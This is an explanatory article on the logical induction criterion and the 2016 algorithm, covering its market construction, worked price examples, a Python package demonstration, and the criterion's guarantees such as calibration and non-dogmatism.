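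This matters little for theorems, since the axioms determine them in advance. But nobody knows a list of measurements beforehand, so we want a single rule for turning lists into prices that works whichever list arrives. We can call this requirement the *universal* version of the criterion. The 2016 algorithm satisfies it for all the lists the paper allows, because the same construction works for every deductive process.

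In the forum discussion of Xu's guide, one participant argued that the paper should have used the universal version as its definition, because universality is what makes logical induction interesting. The participant was replying to a worry that a market fixed at a logical inductor's limiting prices is not a logical inductor.

A simpler example shows how perfect prices can fail the criterion. Suppose the result of coin toss n is added to the list on day n, and a market prices heads on every toss correctly, at $1 or $0, from the start. On day n, a trader bets against the market's price for toss 2n, selling a share if the price is $1 and taking a free one if it is $0. None of these bets can lose money. After day 100, 50 of the tosses the trader has bet on are not yet on the list, so its holdings are worth $50 in some plausible world. This figure grows without bound, so the trader exploits the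 market, even though it never makes any money.

The participant found this puzzling but not damning, and described a weaker criterion that accepts markets with constant prices. Citing an unpublished result from memory, the participant said that any rule meeting the weaker criterion for every list also meets the original one. If this is right, the choice between the two criteria matters only for markets designed for a particular list, and such markets can rely on knowing the answers in advance instead of learning them.

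## How does the algorithm find its prices?

The 2016 algorithm works for any deductive process, and much of it doesn't use the process. It has three routines. *MarketMaker* takes one trader's formulas for the day and finds prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing. *Budgeter* scales down a trader's orders so that its plausible losses never exceed a set sum. *TradingFirm* combines budgeted traders into one large trader, adding more of them each day. The algorithm runs MarketMaker against TradingFirm every day, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no efficiently computable trader exploits the resulting prices.

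The package described in *Logical induction in Python*, on the public Python package index PyPI, implements this construction and favours simplicity over speed. A trader from a demonstration of the package makes a good first example.

### One trader and one sentence

The trader deals in a single atom, "Socrates is a man". At price p, it buys this many shares:

min(1, max(−1, 8 − 10p))

It buys one share at any price up to 70 cents, then less and less as the price rises, and nothing at 80 cents. Above 80 cents it sells, reaching one full share at 90 cents. Here is what a day's trade is worth at various prices:

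| Price | Shares bought | Value if true | Value if false | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 1 | +$0.50 | −$0.50 | $0.50 |
| $0.79 | 0.1 | +$0.021 | −$0.079 | $0.021 |
| $0.80 | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $0.81 | −0.1 | −$0.019 | +$0.081 | $0.081 |
| $1.00 | −1 | $0 | +$1.00 | $1.00 |

At 79 cents the trader buys a tenth of a share and gains 2.1 cents if Socrates is a man. At 81 cents it sells a tenth of a share and gains 8.1 cents if he isn't. The only price at which it can't gain anything is 80 cents, and the program returns a price of 4/5.

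The market faces only this trader, which behaves as if the sentence had an 80% chance of being true, so the price settles at 80% and is not evidence about Socrates.

### The map that adjusts prices

With one sentence, we can read the answer off the formula. With many sentences it's harder, because a trader's order for one sentence may depend on the prices of all the others. Garrabrant and colleagues handle the general case with a rule for adjusting prices. Let V(A) be a trial price for A, and let T(V)[A] be the number of shares of A that the trader would buy at the trial prices, negative if it would sell. The rule changes every price at once:

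new price of A = max(0, min(1, V(A) + T(V)[A]))

The map raises the price of whatever the trader buys and lowers the price of whatever it sells, keeping every price between 0 and 1. It does this by adding a number of shares to a price, which makes no economic sense, and Garrabrant and colleagues call this an odd property of the map. But the proof only needs the prices to move in the right direction.

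A *fixed point* is a set of prices that the rule leaves unchanged. If the trader buys A at a fixed point, the price must already be $1, because otherwise the rule would raise it. If the trader sells A, the price must already be $0. Neither trade can make money in any world.

When there is only one sentence to price, the rule that adjusts prices can't lower a price of 0 or raise a price of 1. Because the trader's formulas are continuous, the rule must then have a fixed point, which is a price from 0 to 1 that it leaves unchanged.

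The prices of k sentences are a point in a k-dimensional cube, and the rule maps each point of the cube to a point in the same cube. By *Brouwer's fixed-point theorem*, every continuous function from such a cube to itself leaves at least one point in place. The theorem applies for any number of sentences and any formulas a trader is allowed to write.

One example is the trader that compares A with "not not A". If A has price p and "not not A" has price q, the trader buys q − p shares of A and sells q − p shares of "not not A". The new price of A is p + (q − p) = q, and the new price of "not not A" is q − (q − p) = p, so the rule swaps the two prices. Its fixed points are the pairs of equal prices. MarketMaker therefore prices the two equivalent sentences almost equally without using any logic, because their equivalence is already built into the trader.

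Applying the rule over and over doesn't always lead to a fixed point. Prices of 40 and 60 cents would swap places forever. With the Socrates trader, a price of 79 cents goes to 89 cents, then to 0, and then alternates between $1 and 0 forever. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists, but gives no method of finding it.

### Searching through fractions

Some fixed points are also irrational, so a belief state, which has to be a finite list of fractions, can't contain them. For example, a trader that buys 1 − 2p² shares at price p stops trading only when p is the square root of one half.

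On day n, MarketMaker therefore accepts any prices at which the day's trade could gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars. The trade's largest possible gain is a continuous function of the prices and is at most zero at the fixed point, so it stays below 1/2ⁿ in a small region around that point. Every such region contains points where all the prices are fractions. MarketMaker goes through the possible belief states one by one and stops at the first that meets the limit. It can do this without locating the fixed point, because it tests each candidate by putting the prices into the trader's formulas.

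Suppose the Socrates trader, which uses the same formula every day, is the only trader, and MarketMaker tries fractions in order of their denominators: 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4 and so on.

| Day | Tolerance | Prices that pass (rounded) | First fraction that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | 0.500 to 0.858 | 1/2 |
| 2 | $0.25 | 0.713 to 0.830 | 3/4 |
| 3 | $0.125 | 0.750 to 0.815 | 3/4 |
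| 4 | $0.0625 | 0.773 to 0.808 | 4/5 |

From day 4 on, the price is 4/5 and the trader stops trading. If Socrates is a man, the trader has gained 50 cents on day 1 and 12.5 cents on each of days 2 and 3, or 75 cents in total.

The tolerances 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to less than 1 over any number of days. A trader that faces MarketMaker alone therefore never has holdings worth more than $1 in any world, so it doesn't exploit the market. This holds for every deductive process, since MarketMaker doesn't read the list.

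### Why adding traders together isn't enough

The criterion has to hold for all efficiently computable traders at once, and in general no prices stop them all from trading. Adding up their orders and giving MarketMaker the sum, as if it came from a single trader, works only if one trader's losses cannot cancel out another's gains.

Suppose the Socrates trader is the buyer, and a seller uses the formula min(1, max(−1, 4 − 10p)), so it buys below 40 cents and sells above. At 60 cents, the buyer buys one share and the seller sells one. Their trades sum to zero, so MarketMaker can keep the price at 60 cents forever. But if "Socrates is a man" has been on the list since day 1, the buyer gains 40 cents a day without risk and exploits the market. The seller loses the same amount, so their combined gain is zero.

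A real seller would run out of money. Budgeter imposes this on every trader.

### Budgeter

Budgeter takes a trader and a budget of b dollars, where b is a whole number. For each plausible world, it works out how much the trader would have left if that world were the true one. It then multiplies all of the day's orders by the same factor:

factor = the smallest value, over all plausible worlds, of 1/max(1, today's loss / money left)

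If the trader can afford today's loss in every plausible world, the factor is 1 and its trade is unchanged. If at worst it could lose twice what it has left in a plausible world, the factor is 1/2. A trader whose original trades have already reached a loss of b in some world that was plausible at the time can make no more trades.

Here is the seller with a budget of $1, with the price held at 60 cents and the sentence on the list:

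| Day | Money left before trading | Shares sold | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 | 1 | $0.40 |
| 2 | $0.60 | 1 | $0.40 |
| 3 | $0.20 | 0.5 | $0.20 |
| 4 onwards | $0 | 0 | $0 |

Today's loss depends on prices that MarketMaker hasn't chosen yet, so the factor must also be a formula in those prices. It can be built from the same building blocks as trades, because they include the "safe" reciprocal and the money left from earlier days is a known positive number. A budgeted trade is therefore still a valid trade that MarketMaker can handle like any other.

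A budget can also stop a good trader. For example, the earlier trader buys a share of "1+1=2" for 50 cents every day until the sentence appears on the list on day 10. With a budget of $4, it has to stop after day 8, because it has spent $4 and the sentence is still false in some plausible world. It can't start again on day 10, even though that world is no longer plausible by then. With a budget of $5, it never has to stop, because its worst plausible value is −$4.50.

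A trader that exploits a market has limited plausible losses by definition, so some whole number of dollars exceeds them all. With that budget, Budgeter leaves the trader's trades unchanged. Nobody can tell in advance which budget is large enough, so the algorithm has to use all of them.

### TradingFirm

TradingFirm needs a list that includes every efficiently computable trader. No program can decide in general which programs run in polynomial time, so Garrabrant and colleagues use the standard technique of listing all pairs of a program and a polynomial. To get a pair's trade for day n, they run the program on input n for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program finishes in time and outputs a valid trade, they use that trade. Otherwise, the pair trades nothing that day. Every pair is then an efficiently computable trader, and every such trader appears on the list.

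The kth trader joins on day k. TradingFirm includes a copy of it for every budget b and multiplies the copy's orders by a weight of 1/2^(k+b):

| | Budget $1 | Budget $2 | Budget $3 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trader 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |
| Trader 2 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 | … |
| Trader 3 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/64 | … |
| … | … | … | … | … |

Each row is infinite, but a program can still add it up. The number of shares a trader buys or sells is given by a formula in the prices. Prices lie between 0 and 1, so a program can calculate an upper limit on what the trader could have lost by day n. All copies with a budget above that limit make the same trades, so a single term with their combined weight can replace them.

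The weights are small enough to limit the firm's total losses. A copy with a budget of b can lose at most b dollars, so the firm can lose at most $2, the sum of b/2^(k+b) over all traders and budgets. If every copy had the same weight, the firm's possible losses would be unlimited, and it couldn't exploit any market even if one of its traders did.

Suppose for simplicity that the buyer and the seller have equal total weight. Once the seller's copies with budgets of $1 and $2 run out of money, only a quarter of its weight remains. The orders now cancel at 77.5 cents, where the buyer orders a quarter of a share. Near 80 cents, a copy that sells one share a day loses about 20 cents a day, so a copy with a budget of b dollars lasts roughly 5b days. The seller's remaining weight therefore halves about every five days. The amount the buyer can gain in a day halves at the same rate, so its total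 gain is finite.

### From the sum back to each trader

On each day n, the algorithm takes three steps. TradingFirm uses the list and the earlier prices to write the day's combined trade, leaving that day's prices as symbols. MarketMaker searches for prices at which this trade can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars. The algorithm then records those prices.

To prove that the result is a logical inductor, suppose that the kth trader exploits the market. Dropping its trades before day k changes its gains and losses by a limited amount, so it still exploits the market if it starts on day k. With a large enough budget b, Budgeter doesn't interfere with it. In any plausible world, let G be the value of this copy's holdings before weighting. All the other copies together can lose at most $2, so

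value of the firm's holdings ≥ G/2^(k+b) − 2

If G has no upper limit, neither does the value of the firm's holdings. But MarketMaker keeps that value below $1 in every world. This is a contradiction, so no efficiently computable trader exploits the market.

The same inequality limits how much a trader can gain. Since the firm's holdings are worth less than $1, G must be less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For the third trader with a budget of $5, the limit is 3 × 2⁸ = $768. For the 300th trader with a budget of $10, it is about 6 × 10⁹³ dollars. Any finite limit satisfies the criterion, but this one offers a user little protection against traders far down the list.

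### Where the atoms matter

MarketMaker treats every sentence in the day's trade as unrelated to the others. For k sentences, it allows all 2ᵏ ways of making them true or false, including those where A and "not A" are both true. The best combination for the trader therefore makes each sentence it buys true and each sentence it sells false, so MarketMaker doesn't have to check every combination.

Budgeter can't use this shortcut, because it counts only plausible worlds, which are the combinations that obey the rules for the connectives and fit the list. To identify them, it checks truth assignments for the atoms, and k atoms have 2ᵏ assignments. For 40 threshold atoms, a plain search would check about a trillion assignments to find the 41 that satisfy the ordering constraints.

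Budgeter's check is the only place where the algorithm uses logic or the deductive process. If a list says that the sky is blue or green but not both, MarketMaker still considers a world where it is neither, but Budgeter doesn't. A trader that sells one share of each colour for a total of $1.05 gains 5 cents in every plausible world, so its budget doesn't limit the trade. A trader that buys both shares at that price loses 5 cents in every plausible world. If it keeps doing so, its copies run out of money one after another, and prices come to satisfy the constraint as a result.

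### Which sentences get a price

Only sentences in the day's combined trade can have a price above zero, so a sentence's price stays at zero at least until a trader that deals in it joins the firm. That trader may join long before or long after the sentence appears on the list.

Whoever writes the program chooses the order of the traders. Two versions that order the traders differently will price different sets of sentences on day 100, and will probably give different prices to many of the sentences they share. Both satisfy the criterion, because every trader has a finite position in both orders.

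The Python package lets the user choose the traders. According to PyPI, its update function takes an observation and a trading algorithm and returns a belief state. The algorithm in the 2016 paper would instead go through every program and polynomial. Supplying the traders by hand makes small experiments possible, but the prices are then protected only against those traders.

### Socrates has a price of zero

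In one run of the package, the user gives it three observations about Socrates, one at a time. Each comes with a trader that buys the sentence "if Socrates is a man, then Socrates is mortal" when it costs less than 50 cents.

| Update | Observation | Price of "Socrates is a man" | Price of "if Socrates is a man, then Socrates is mortal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If Socrates is a man, then Socrates is mortal | 0 | 0 |
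| 2 | Socrates is mortal | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Socrates is a man | 0 | 1 |

The package prices the "if ... then" sentence at zero just after receiving it as true. Two updates later, it does the same with "Socrates is a man".

The rules of the 2016 paper allow the first zero, though it looks like a bug. At a price of 0, the trader buys one share. Its copies have weights of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 1/2, so the firm buys half a share for nothing. The firm could gain 50 cents, which is exactly the tolerance on day 1.

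The zero after the third update has a simpler explanation. None of the three traders deals in "Socrates is a man", so none of them gains at any price. The observation can't change this, because the list affects prices only through the traders.

Neither zero violates the logical induction criterion, because prices over a finite number of days cannot violate it. If the full algorithm kept pricing "Socrates is a man" at zero, a trader that collects free shares would eventually join the firm, and MarketMaker would have to raise the price. The run stops after three updates and never includes such a trader.

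A similar run, shown on PyPI, uses sentences about the sky. After the first update, "the sky is blue" costs $1 and "the sky is blue or the sky is green" costs $0, although the first sentence implies the second. After the second update, the two prices are swapped. A user could not learn the colour of the sky from either belief state.

### How long does it take?

The cost of a day's prices grows exponentially for several reasons, and the factors multiply.

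One difficulty is the number of candidate belief states. If MarketMaker tried every price in whole cents for ten sentences, it would have 101¹⁰, or about 10²⁰, candidates. The tolerance also halves every day. If this means that prices have to be twice as fine, ten sentences have about a thousand times as many candidates as the day before. The search can be short when there is a fixed point with small denominators, such as 4/5, but such a fixed point isn't guaranteed.

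The amount of computation also depends on the number of worlds, which are assignments of true or false to the sentences. The simplest version of the program tests each candidate set of prices against every world, so each additional sentence doubles the work.

The formulas also grow. Budgeter's factor compares all the plausible worlds, and the part for each world contains its own copy of the day's trade. With 20 unrelated atoms, the formula for one trader with one budget could contain a million copies, and MarketMaker has to evaluate that formula for every candidate.

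None of this includes the wait for a useful trader to join. Most short programs do nothing useful, so a trader that uses facts about prime numbers might be billions of places down a plain list of all programs. It would then join only after billions of days, with a weight of one over two to the power of billions.

Garrabrant and colleagues don't give a running time, which they call "underspecified" because it depends heavily on the order in which the program lists traders and fractions. They designed the construction to make the proofs clear, and describe the algorithm as theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical. The criterion doesn't require this particular construction, so other algorithms that need less computation might also satisfy it.

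"Logical Induction" describes a likely trade-off between the time it takes to compute each day's prices and the number of days the prices take to settle. However, it proves a limit on every logical inductor over a theory such as Peano arithmetic. No program can calculate, for every theorem and every margin, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1.

If such a program existed, we could test whether any sentence A is a theorem by running two searches side by side. The first looks for a proof of A. The second goes through different margins and the days after the program's deadline for each, looking for a day when the price of A is further from $1 than the margin. If A is a theorem, the first search succeeds and the second never does. If A isn't a theorem, its price settles below $1, so the second search succeeds. One of the two always succeeds, so we could decide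 whether any sentence is a theorem, which no program can do.

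## What does the criterion guarantee about the resulting probabilities?

A logical inductor may set any price on any particular day, so the criterion's guarantees concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove twelve groups of them, including some about the prices the inductor sets on sentences about its own prices. Most of the proofs are by contradiction. If the prices lacked some desirable property forever, an efficiently computable trader could make unlimited gains from the defect at limited risk. No such trader exploits a logical inductor, so its prices must have the property.

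### Prices settle down

The price of each sentence approaches a limit, written P∞. Suppose instead that the price of Goldbach's conjecture fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader could gradually buy one share as the price fell from 45 to 40 cents, then gradually sell it as the price rose from 55 to 60 cents. Trading gradually keeps the trader's formulas continuous. Each round trip would earn at least 10 cents, and the trader could repeat it infinitely often.

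This trader doesn't have to predict when the next swing will come. The price levels are written into its program, and for every market that swings forever, some trader has suitable levels.

The trader does have to limit its holdings. A trader that bought 10 shares in the first dip, 100 in the second and 1,000 in the third would profit from every swing, but its possible losses would be unlimited, so it wouldn't exploit the market. A trader that never holds more than one share can't lose more than 45 cents.

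### The limits are coherent

Garrabrant and colleagues prove three facts about the limiting prices:

- If the theory proves A, then P∞(A) = 1.
- If the theory refutes A, then P∞(A) = 0.
- If the theory proves that A and B aren't both true, then P∞(A or B) = P∞(A) + P∞(B).

Gaifman's 1964 result implies that the limiting prices come from a probability distribution over the worlds consistent with the theory. For Peano arithmetic, those worlds are its completions, so the limiting prices respect quantifiers as well as connectives. For example, the limiting price of "for all x, P(x)" can't exceed that of "P(3)".

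To see why the third fact holds, let A be "the temperature is below 10" and B "the temperature is 30 or more". Suppose their prices settle at 30 and 20 cents, but the price of "A or B" settles at 40 cents. Each day, a trader buys one share of "A or B" for 40 cents and sells one share each of A and B for 50 cents in total. Once the list excludes the worlds where A and B are both true, the shares cancel out in every plausible world and the trader keeps 10 cents a day. The trader has to wait for the list to do this and for the prices to come close to their limits, but it doesn't have to work out how long that takes, because for any such market there is a trader with a late enough starting day written into its program.

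Demski's process from 2012 is also coherent in the limit. The more distinctive guarantees concern prices on the way there.

### Learning a pattern before the proofs arrive

Let A₁, A₂, A₃, … be theorems that a polynomial-time program can write down, although they may be very hard to prove. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the price of Aₙ on day n approaches $1 as n grows, a result they call *provability induction*.

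"Logical Induction" gives the example of a very slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although the theory can't prove this in general. Let Aₙ be the sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". Each Aₙ is a theorem, because running the program on n proves it, and each is quick to write down.

Suppose that checking Aₙ takes until day 2ⁿ, and a market prices Aₙ at 80 cents on day n, every day. A trader buys one share, waits until the list confirms the sentence, and then buys a share of the current day's sentence. If it notices each confirmation at once, its trades go as follows:

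| Day of purchase | Sentence | Day of confirmation | Total profit by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A₁ | 2 | $0.20 |
| 2 | A₂ | 4 | $0.40 |
| 4 | A₄ | 16 | $0.60 |
| 16 | A₁₆ | 65,536 | $0.80 |
| 65,536 | A₆₅₅₃₆ | a number with 19,729 digits | $1.00 |

The trader never has more than 80 cents at risk and its profit has no limit, so it exploits the market. A logical inductor therefore can't keep this price. Once it has learned the pattern, it prices A₄₀ near $1 on day 40, about a trillion days before the check finishes.

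The table also shows how slowly a single trader can make money, with a profit of 80 cents after 65,536 days. Garrabrant and colleagues chose their traders to make the proofs easy, and they note that a cleverer trader would profit faster.

"Logical Induction" compares the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received many unproved claims from Srinivasa Ramanujan. In the analogy, Hardy checks enough of the claims to start trusting the later ones, even those whose proofs are far beyond him.

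Checking the nth sentence on day n is an arbitrary choice. The even-numbered sentences A₂, A₄, A₆, … and the odd-numbered ones each form a sequence that is easy to write down. The theorem applies to both sequences, so the inductor eventually prices at least two new sentences near $1 each day. By the same argument, it eventually prices sentence number n² near $1 by day n. These prices also stay near $1, since the largest gap between the price of Aₙ and $1, on day n or any later day, shrinks to zero as n grows.

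### Prices that add up

Provability induction doesn't apply to "the program outputs 0 on the input n", because that sentence is true for some inputs and false for others. But for each input, exactly one of the three possible outputs is correct. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the sum of the three sentences' prices on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however slow the program is.

Suppose exactly one of three sentences is true, and their prices are 50, 40 and 30 cents. A trader sells one share of each for $1.20, owes $1 on the true sentence and keeps 20 cents. If the prices added up to 90 cents, it would buy one share of each and gain 10 cents. But until the list excludes them, there are plausible worlds in which all three sentences are true and the sale loses $1.80. The trader therefore waits until the list guarantees its profit on one input before it bets on another.

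If exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the inductor's prices for the seven come to add up to 3, even if nobody can yet tell which three are true.

The same holds for every linear inequality between truth values, as long as a polynomial-time program can list the inequalities. For example, suppose the main program outputs 0 whenever a helper program reports an error on the same input. Then the probability of "the main program outputs 0 on input n" can't keep falling clearly below the probability of "the helper reports an error on input n".

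These results also cover threshold atoms. Suppose we add a new temperature every day, each with its own atoms and ordering constraints. The inductor might price four non-overlapping intervals at 90 cents each on the first few days, but it can't keep making this mistake with each new temperature.

### Which digits of pi have a 10% chance?

When no efficient trader can tell which sentences in a sequence are true, the inductor's probabilities for those sentences approach the fraction of them that are true. The standard example uses digits of pi at positions too far out for an efficient trader to compute.

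Known methods can compute the first n digits of pi in a number of steps that grows no faster than about n², so a polynomial-time trader can calculate the nth digit before it bets on day n. If the digit is a 4 and the market prices each possibility at 10 cents, the trader buys "the nth digit of pi is a 4" and gains 90 cents when the list confirms it. It can do this repeatedly with one share at risk. In a logical inductor, the day-n price of the correct digit therefore approaches $1 as n grows, and the prices of the other nine approach zero.

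For the 10% result, Garrabrant and colleagues use positions given by the *Ackermann function*, which grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height:

| n | Decimal place | Digit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 3 | 61 | 5 |
| 4 | 2^(2^(2^65,536)) − 3 | out of reach |

A program can write the sentence for any n quickly, because it only has to name the position, not calculate it.

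The theorem requires the sequence to be *pseudorandom*. A sequence is pseudorandom with frequency 1/10 if, for every rule that meets two conditions, a tenth of the sentences the rule picks are true in the long run. The rule must pick infinitely many sentences, and a polynomial-time program must be able to write it as continuous formulas in the market's prices. A rule may also pick a sentence partially, with a weight between 0 and 1. For such a sequence, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 10 cents.

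Suppose it didn't, and the price were below 8 cents on infinitely many days. A trader could buy on those days without predicting any particular digit. Its purchases would also follow a rule of this kind, so a tenth of its shares would be worth $1 in the long run, and it would gain at least 2 cents per share on average.

The positions have to be so remote because the rules can use the inductor's prices, and the inductor may do much more computation each day than any trader. If it had already worked out the digits, a rule could read the answers from the prices and pick only the true sentences. The theorem therefore assumes, without proving it, that the digits are unpredictable even with the inductor's help. The 10% is also temporary. Each of these sentences is decidable, so its price eventually goes to 0 or 1.

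### Is it absurd to demand the nth digit by day n?

A standard that requires a limited reasoner to know the nth digit of pi by day n may seem too strict. The digits look patternless, so a sensible person would give each possible digit a probability of one in ten until they had calculated the right one.

The digits of pi aren't arbitrary in the relevant sense, since a short program produces them quickly. The inductor's probabilities have to match the result of a calculation that one of the traders has time to finish, which doesn't require guessing the next digit from the earlier ones. This requirement doesn't extend to every computable sequence. For the digits at the Ackermann positions, the inductor assigns each possible digit a probability of one in ten for the time being, as a sensible person would.

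The objection is stronger if it concerns the amount of computation required. The inductor has to keep up with every polynomial-time calculation, including those that take n⁵⁰ steps and those whose results nobody wants. A person might decide that the digits of pi aren't worth working out and give each possible digit a probability of 10%. It's hard to call that irrational, but the criterion doesn't let the inductor do the same indefinitely.

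### Calibration

A forecaster is *calibrated* if about 80% of the claims they give an 80% chance turn out to be true. Suppose a polynomial-time program writes a sequence of decidable sentences, one for each day, and a logical inductor prices the day's sentence between 75 and 85 cents on infinitely many days. If the fraction of true sentences on those days converges, its limit is between 75% and 85%. If only 60% were true, a trader that sold one share on each of those days would gain at least 15 cents per share on average.

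An overconfident forecaster can fake calibration by giving an 80% chance to some claims that are certainly true, which raises the success rate of their 80% forecasts. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a stronger result, which covers all the rules for picking sentences described above. If the fraction of true sentences among those a rule picks converges, the average price of those sentences converges to the same value. So no efficient rule can pick out sentences that the inductor consistently overprices or underprices.

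The condition that the fraction settles down is necessary. In one of the paper's examples, the sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each group has its own remote digit of pi, and its sentences are all true if that digit is even and all false if it is odd. A reasoner who can't compute the digits should price every sentence at 50 cents. If the group of 1,000 is true and the next group, of 10,000, is false, then at least 90% of the sentences so far are true after the first of these groups, and at most 10% are after the second. Most of the time, the reasoner's prices are far from the fraction of sentences that are true, even though they are as good as they could be.

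The inductor does learn to price these sentences at 50 cents, assuming the digits are unpredictable. To prove this, Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the definition of pseudorandom so that it covers only rules that spread their choices out in time. Such a rule can't put much weight on new sentences until the earlier ones have been shown to be true or false, so it can't pick a large group at once.

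### Sentences the theory never settles

A sentence's limiting price is above 0 if the theory doesn't refute it and below 1 if the theory doesn't prove it. Garrabrant and colleagues call this *non-dogmatism*.

A trader can collect free shares if a price stays at zero, and a trader with $1 can also profit if the price approaches zero without reaching it. It buys one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. If the price approaches zero, the trader buys infinitely many shares without ever spending more than $1 in total. The list never rules out the worlds where the sentence is true, so the highest plausible value of the trader's holdings has no limit.

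*Cromwell's rule*, named by the statistician Dennis Lindley, is the advice never to assign a probability of 0 or 1 except to logical truths and falsehoods. A logical inductor can break this rule on particular days, but not in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues note in their shorter 2017 paper that obeying the rule in the limit makes it easy to condition on sentences the theory leaves open, whereas conditioning can cause problems for a reasoner with dogmatic beliefs.

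The minimum distance from 0 and 1 depends on how complex the sentence is. Let κ(A) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints A. There is a positive constant C, which depends on the inductor, such that every sentence A the theory doesn't refute satisfies

P∞(A) ≥ C × 2^(−κ(A))

If C is 1/100, a sentence that a 10-bit program can print has a limiting price of at least about 1 in 100,000. For a sentence that needs 20 bits, the minimum is about 1 in 100 million. If the theory doesn't prove A, A's limiting price is below 1 by at least the same amount.

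This is only a minimum, not an estimate of the limiting price. "x is below 20.4817" takes a longer program to print than "x is below 20", so its minimum is lower. But its limiting price can't be lower, because the ordering constraints put that price between the limiting prices of "x is below 20" and "x is below 21".

Non-dogmatism has the awkward consequence that an inductor's probability for a generalization may stay below 1 in the limit, even when every instance is a theorem. The inductor comes to assign a probability near 1 to each new case of "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on the input n". But the theory can't prove "for all n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on the input n", so the limiting probability of this sentence is below 1. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their algorithm. They add that no computable method can have coherent limits and also assign every such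 generalization a probability that approaches 1 as the method sees all the examples.

### Logic doesn't make a temperature Gaussian

So far, the numbers have come from proofs or from frequencies. For a single temperature x that the theory leaves open, there is neither. The ordering constraints on its threshold atoms require only that a higher threshold has at least as high a limiting price. All three columns of prices in this table satisfy them:

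| Sentence | Gaussian with mean 20 and standard deviation 10 | Almost always hot | Either cold or very hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| x is below 10 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| x is below 20 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| x is below 30 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.51 |

Adding more thresholds wouldn't help, because they would only add constraints on the order of the prices. Setting Gaussian prices in the first day's belief state wouldn't help either. The result would still be a logical inductor, but the criterion doesn't require any later price to resemble the first day's.

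The criterion doesn't fix these limits either, so two logical inductors can disagree forever. We can see this by conditioning. Let A be an atom that the theory leaves open, and let b be a new atom that the theory doesn't mention. Suppose that one inductor's limiting prices give a probability of 1/4 to each combination of truth values for A and b, so that A ends up at 1/2. Now condition its prices on "if b, then A":

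| A | b | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| true | false | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| false | false | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| false | true | 1/4 | 0 |

The limiting price of A is now 2/3. By the theorem on conditioning, the new prices are a logical inductor over the theory with "if b, then A" added. This sentence doesn't rule out any combination of values for the original atoms, because b can be false. So if we ignore all the sentences that mention b, the old and new prices are both logical inductors over the original theory, with A at 1/2 and 2/3 respectively. Conditioning raises the price of A for every logical inductor, even if the rows don't each have probability 1/4, because non-dogmatism guarantees that the last row has some probability in the limit.

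In the 2016 algorithm, the order of the traders affects the price of such an atom. The buyer and the seller from the Socrates example stop trading at 80 and 40 cents, and whichever comes first has twice the total weight of the other. If the buyer comes first, their orders cancel at 75 cents, where the buyer buys half a share and the seller sells a whole one. If the seller comes first, they cancel at 45 cents. These are the prices with no other traders and before any copies run out of money, so they aren't the limits. Because the list never settles the atom, no later entry will show which order was better.

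This doesn't mean that the inductor has made a mistake about A. Bayesian reasoners also need a starting distribution, and two Bayesians can disagree forever about a question that no evidence bears on. But a Bayesian can write down a Gaussian as the starting distribution, while a user of the 2016 algorithm can only change the order of the traders and hope this has the right effect.

### How a distribution can still enter

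One way is through repeated data. Suppose each day's noon temperature has its own threshold atoms, and the readings are added to the list as they arrive. Suppose also that 16% of the readings are below 10 degrees, 50% below 20 and 84% below 30, and that no efficient trader can pick out days with different frequencies, even with access to the list. The prices for the nth day's temperature then approach 0.16, 0.50 and 0.84. The inductor has learned the Gaussian's values at those three thresholds without being given the Gaussian as an assumption.

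The more general theorem that covers the groups of sentences above also allows a different frequency for each day, as long as an efficient program can write it as a formula in the prices. If 80% of readings are below 10 degrees in January and 5% are in July, and the readings are otherwise unpredictable, the prices track those frequencies. However, these theorems concern sequences, so they don't apply to a quantity that occurs only once, unless something on the list connects it to others.

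We can also condition the limiting prices on a record of past temperatures written as bits. Because these prices dominate the universal semimeasure, they predict nearly as well as any computable forecasting rule over a long record. For example, if a rule that always forecasts from a Gaussian with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10 does well, the conditioned prices must also do well.

We could also use conditioning to set a probability ourselves, as conditioning on "if b, then A" raised the probability of A from 1/2 to 2/3. But to get a particular value, we would need to know the original limits, which no program can compute exactly.

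We can also use arithmetic, by reading three neighbouring digits of pi at a remote position as a decimal u between 0 and 1. We then define a quantity y to be below 10 when u is below 0.159, below 20 when u is below 0.5, and below 30 when u is below 0.841. If we define a new y in this way for each n and the digits are unpredictable, the prices approach the Gaussian values. This works for an invented quantity but not for a real temperature, because putting the same rules on the list for tomorrow's weather would make the digits of pi determine whether it will be cold.

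### Putting the numbers in directly

*Markov logic networks*, which Matthew Richardson and Pedro Domingos introduced in 2006, offer a more direct method. The user attaches a weight to each sentence, and the probability of a world is proportional to e raised to the total weight of the sentences that are true in it. (A sentence with variables counts once for each way of filling them in that makes it true.)

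Suppose that the only sentence is "if it is raining, the street is wet", with a weight of ln 9, or about 2.2. The sentence is true in three of the four worlds, and each of these is nine times as probable as the fourth, in which it is raining and the street is dry. The three worlds therefore have a probability of 9/28 each, or about 32%, and the fourth has 1/28, or about 4%. In logical induction, the user can't enter this nine-to-one ratio. The user can only put the sentence on the list, which excludes the fourth world, or leave it off, in which case the traders determine its price.

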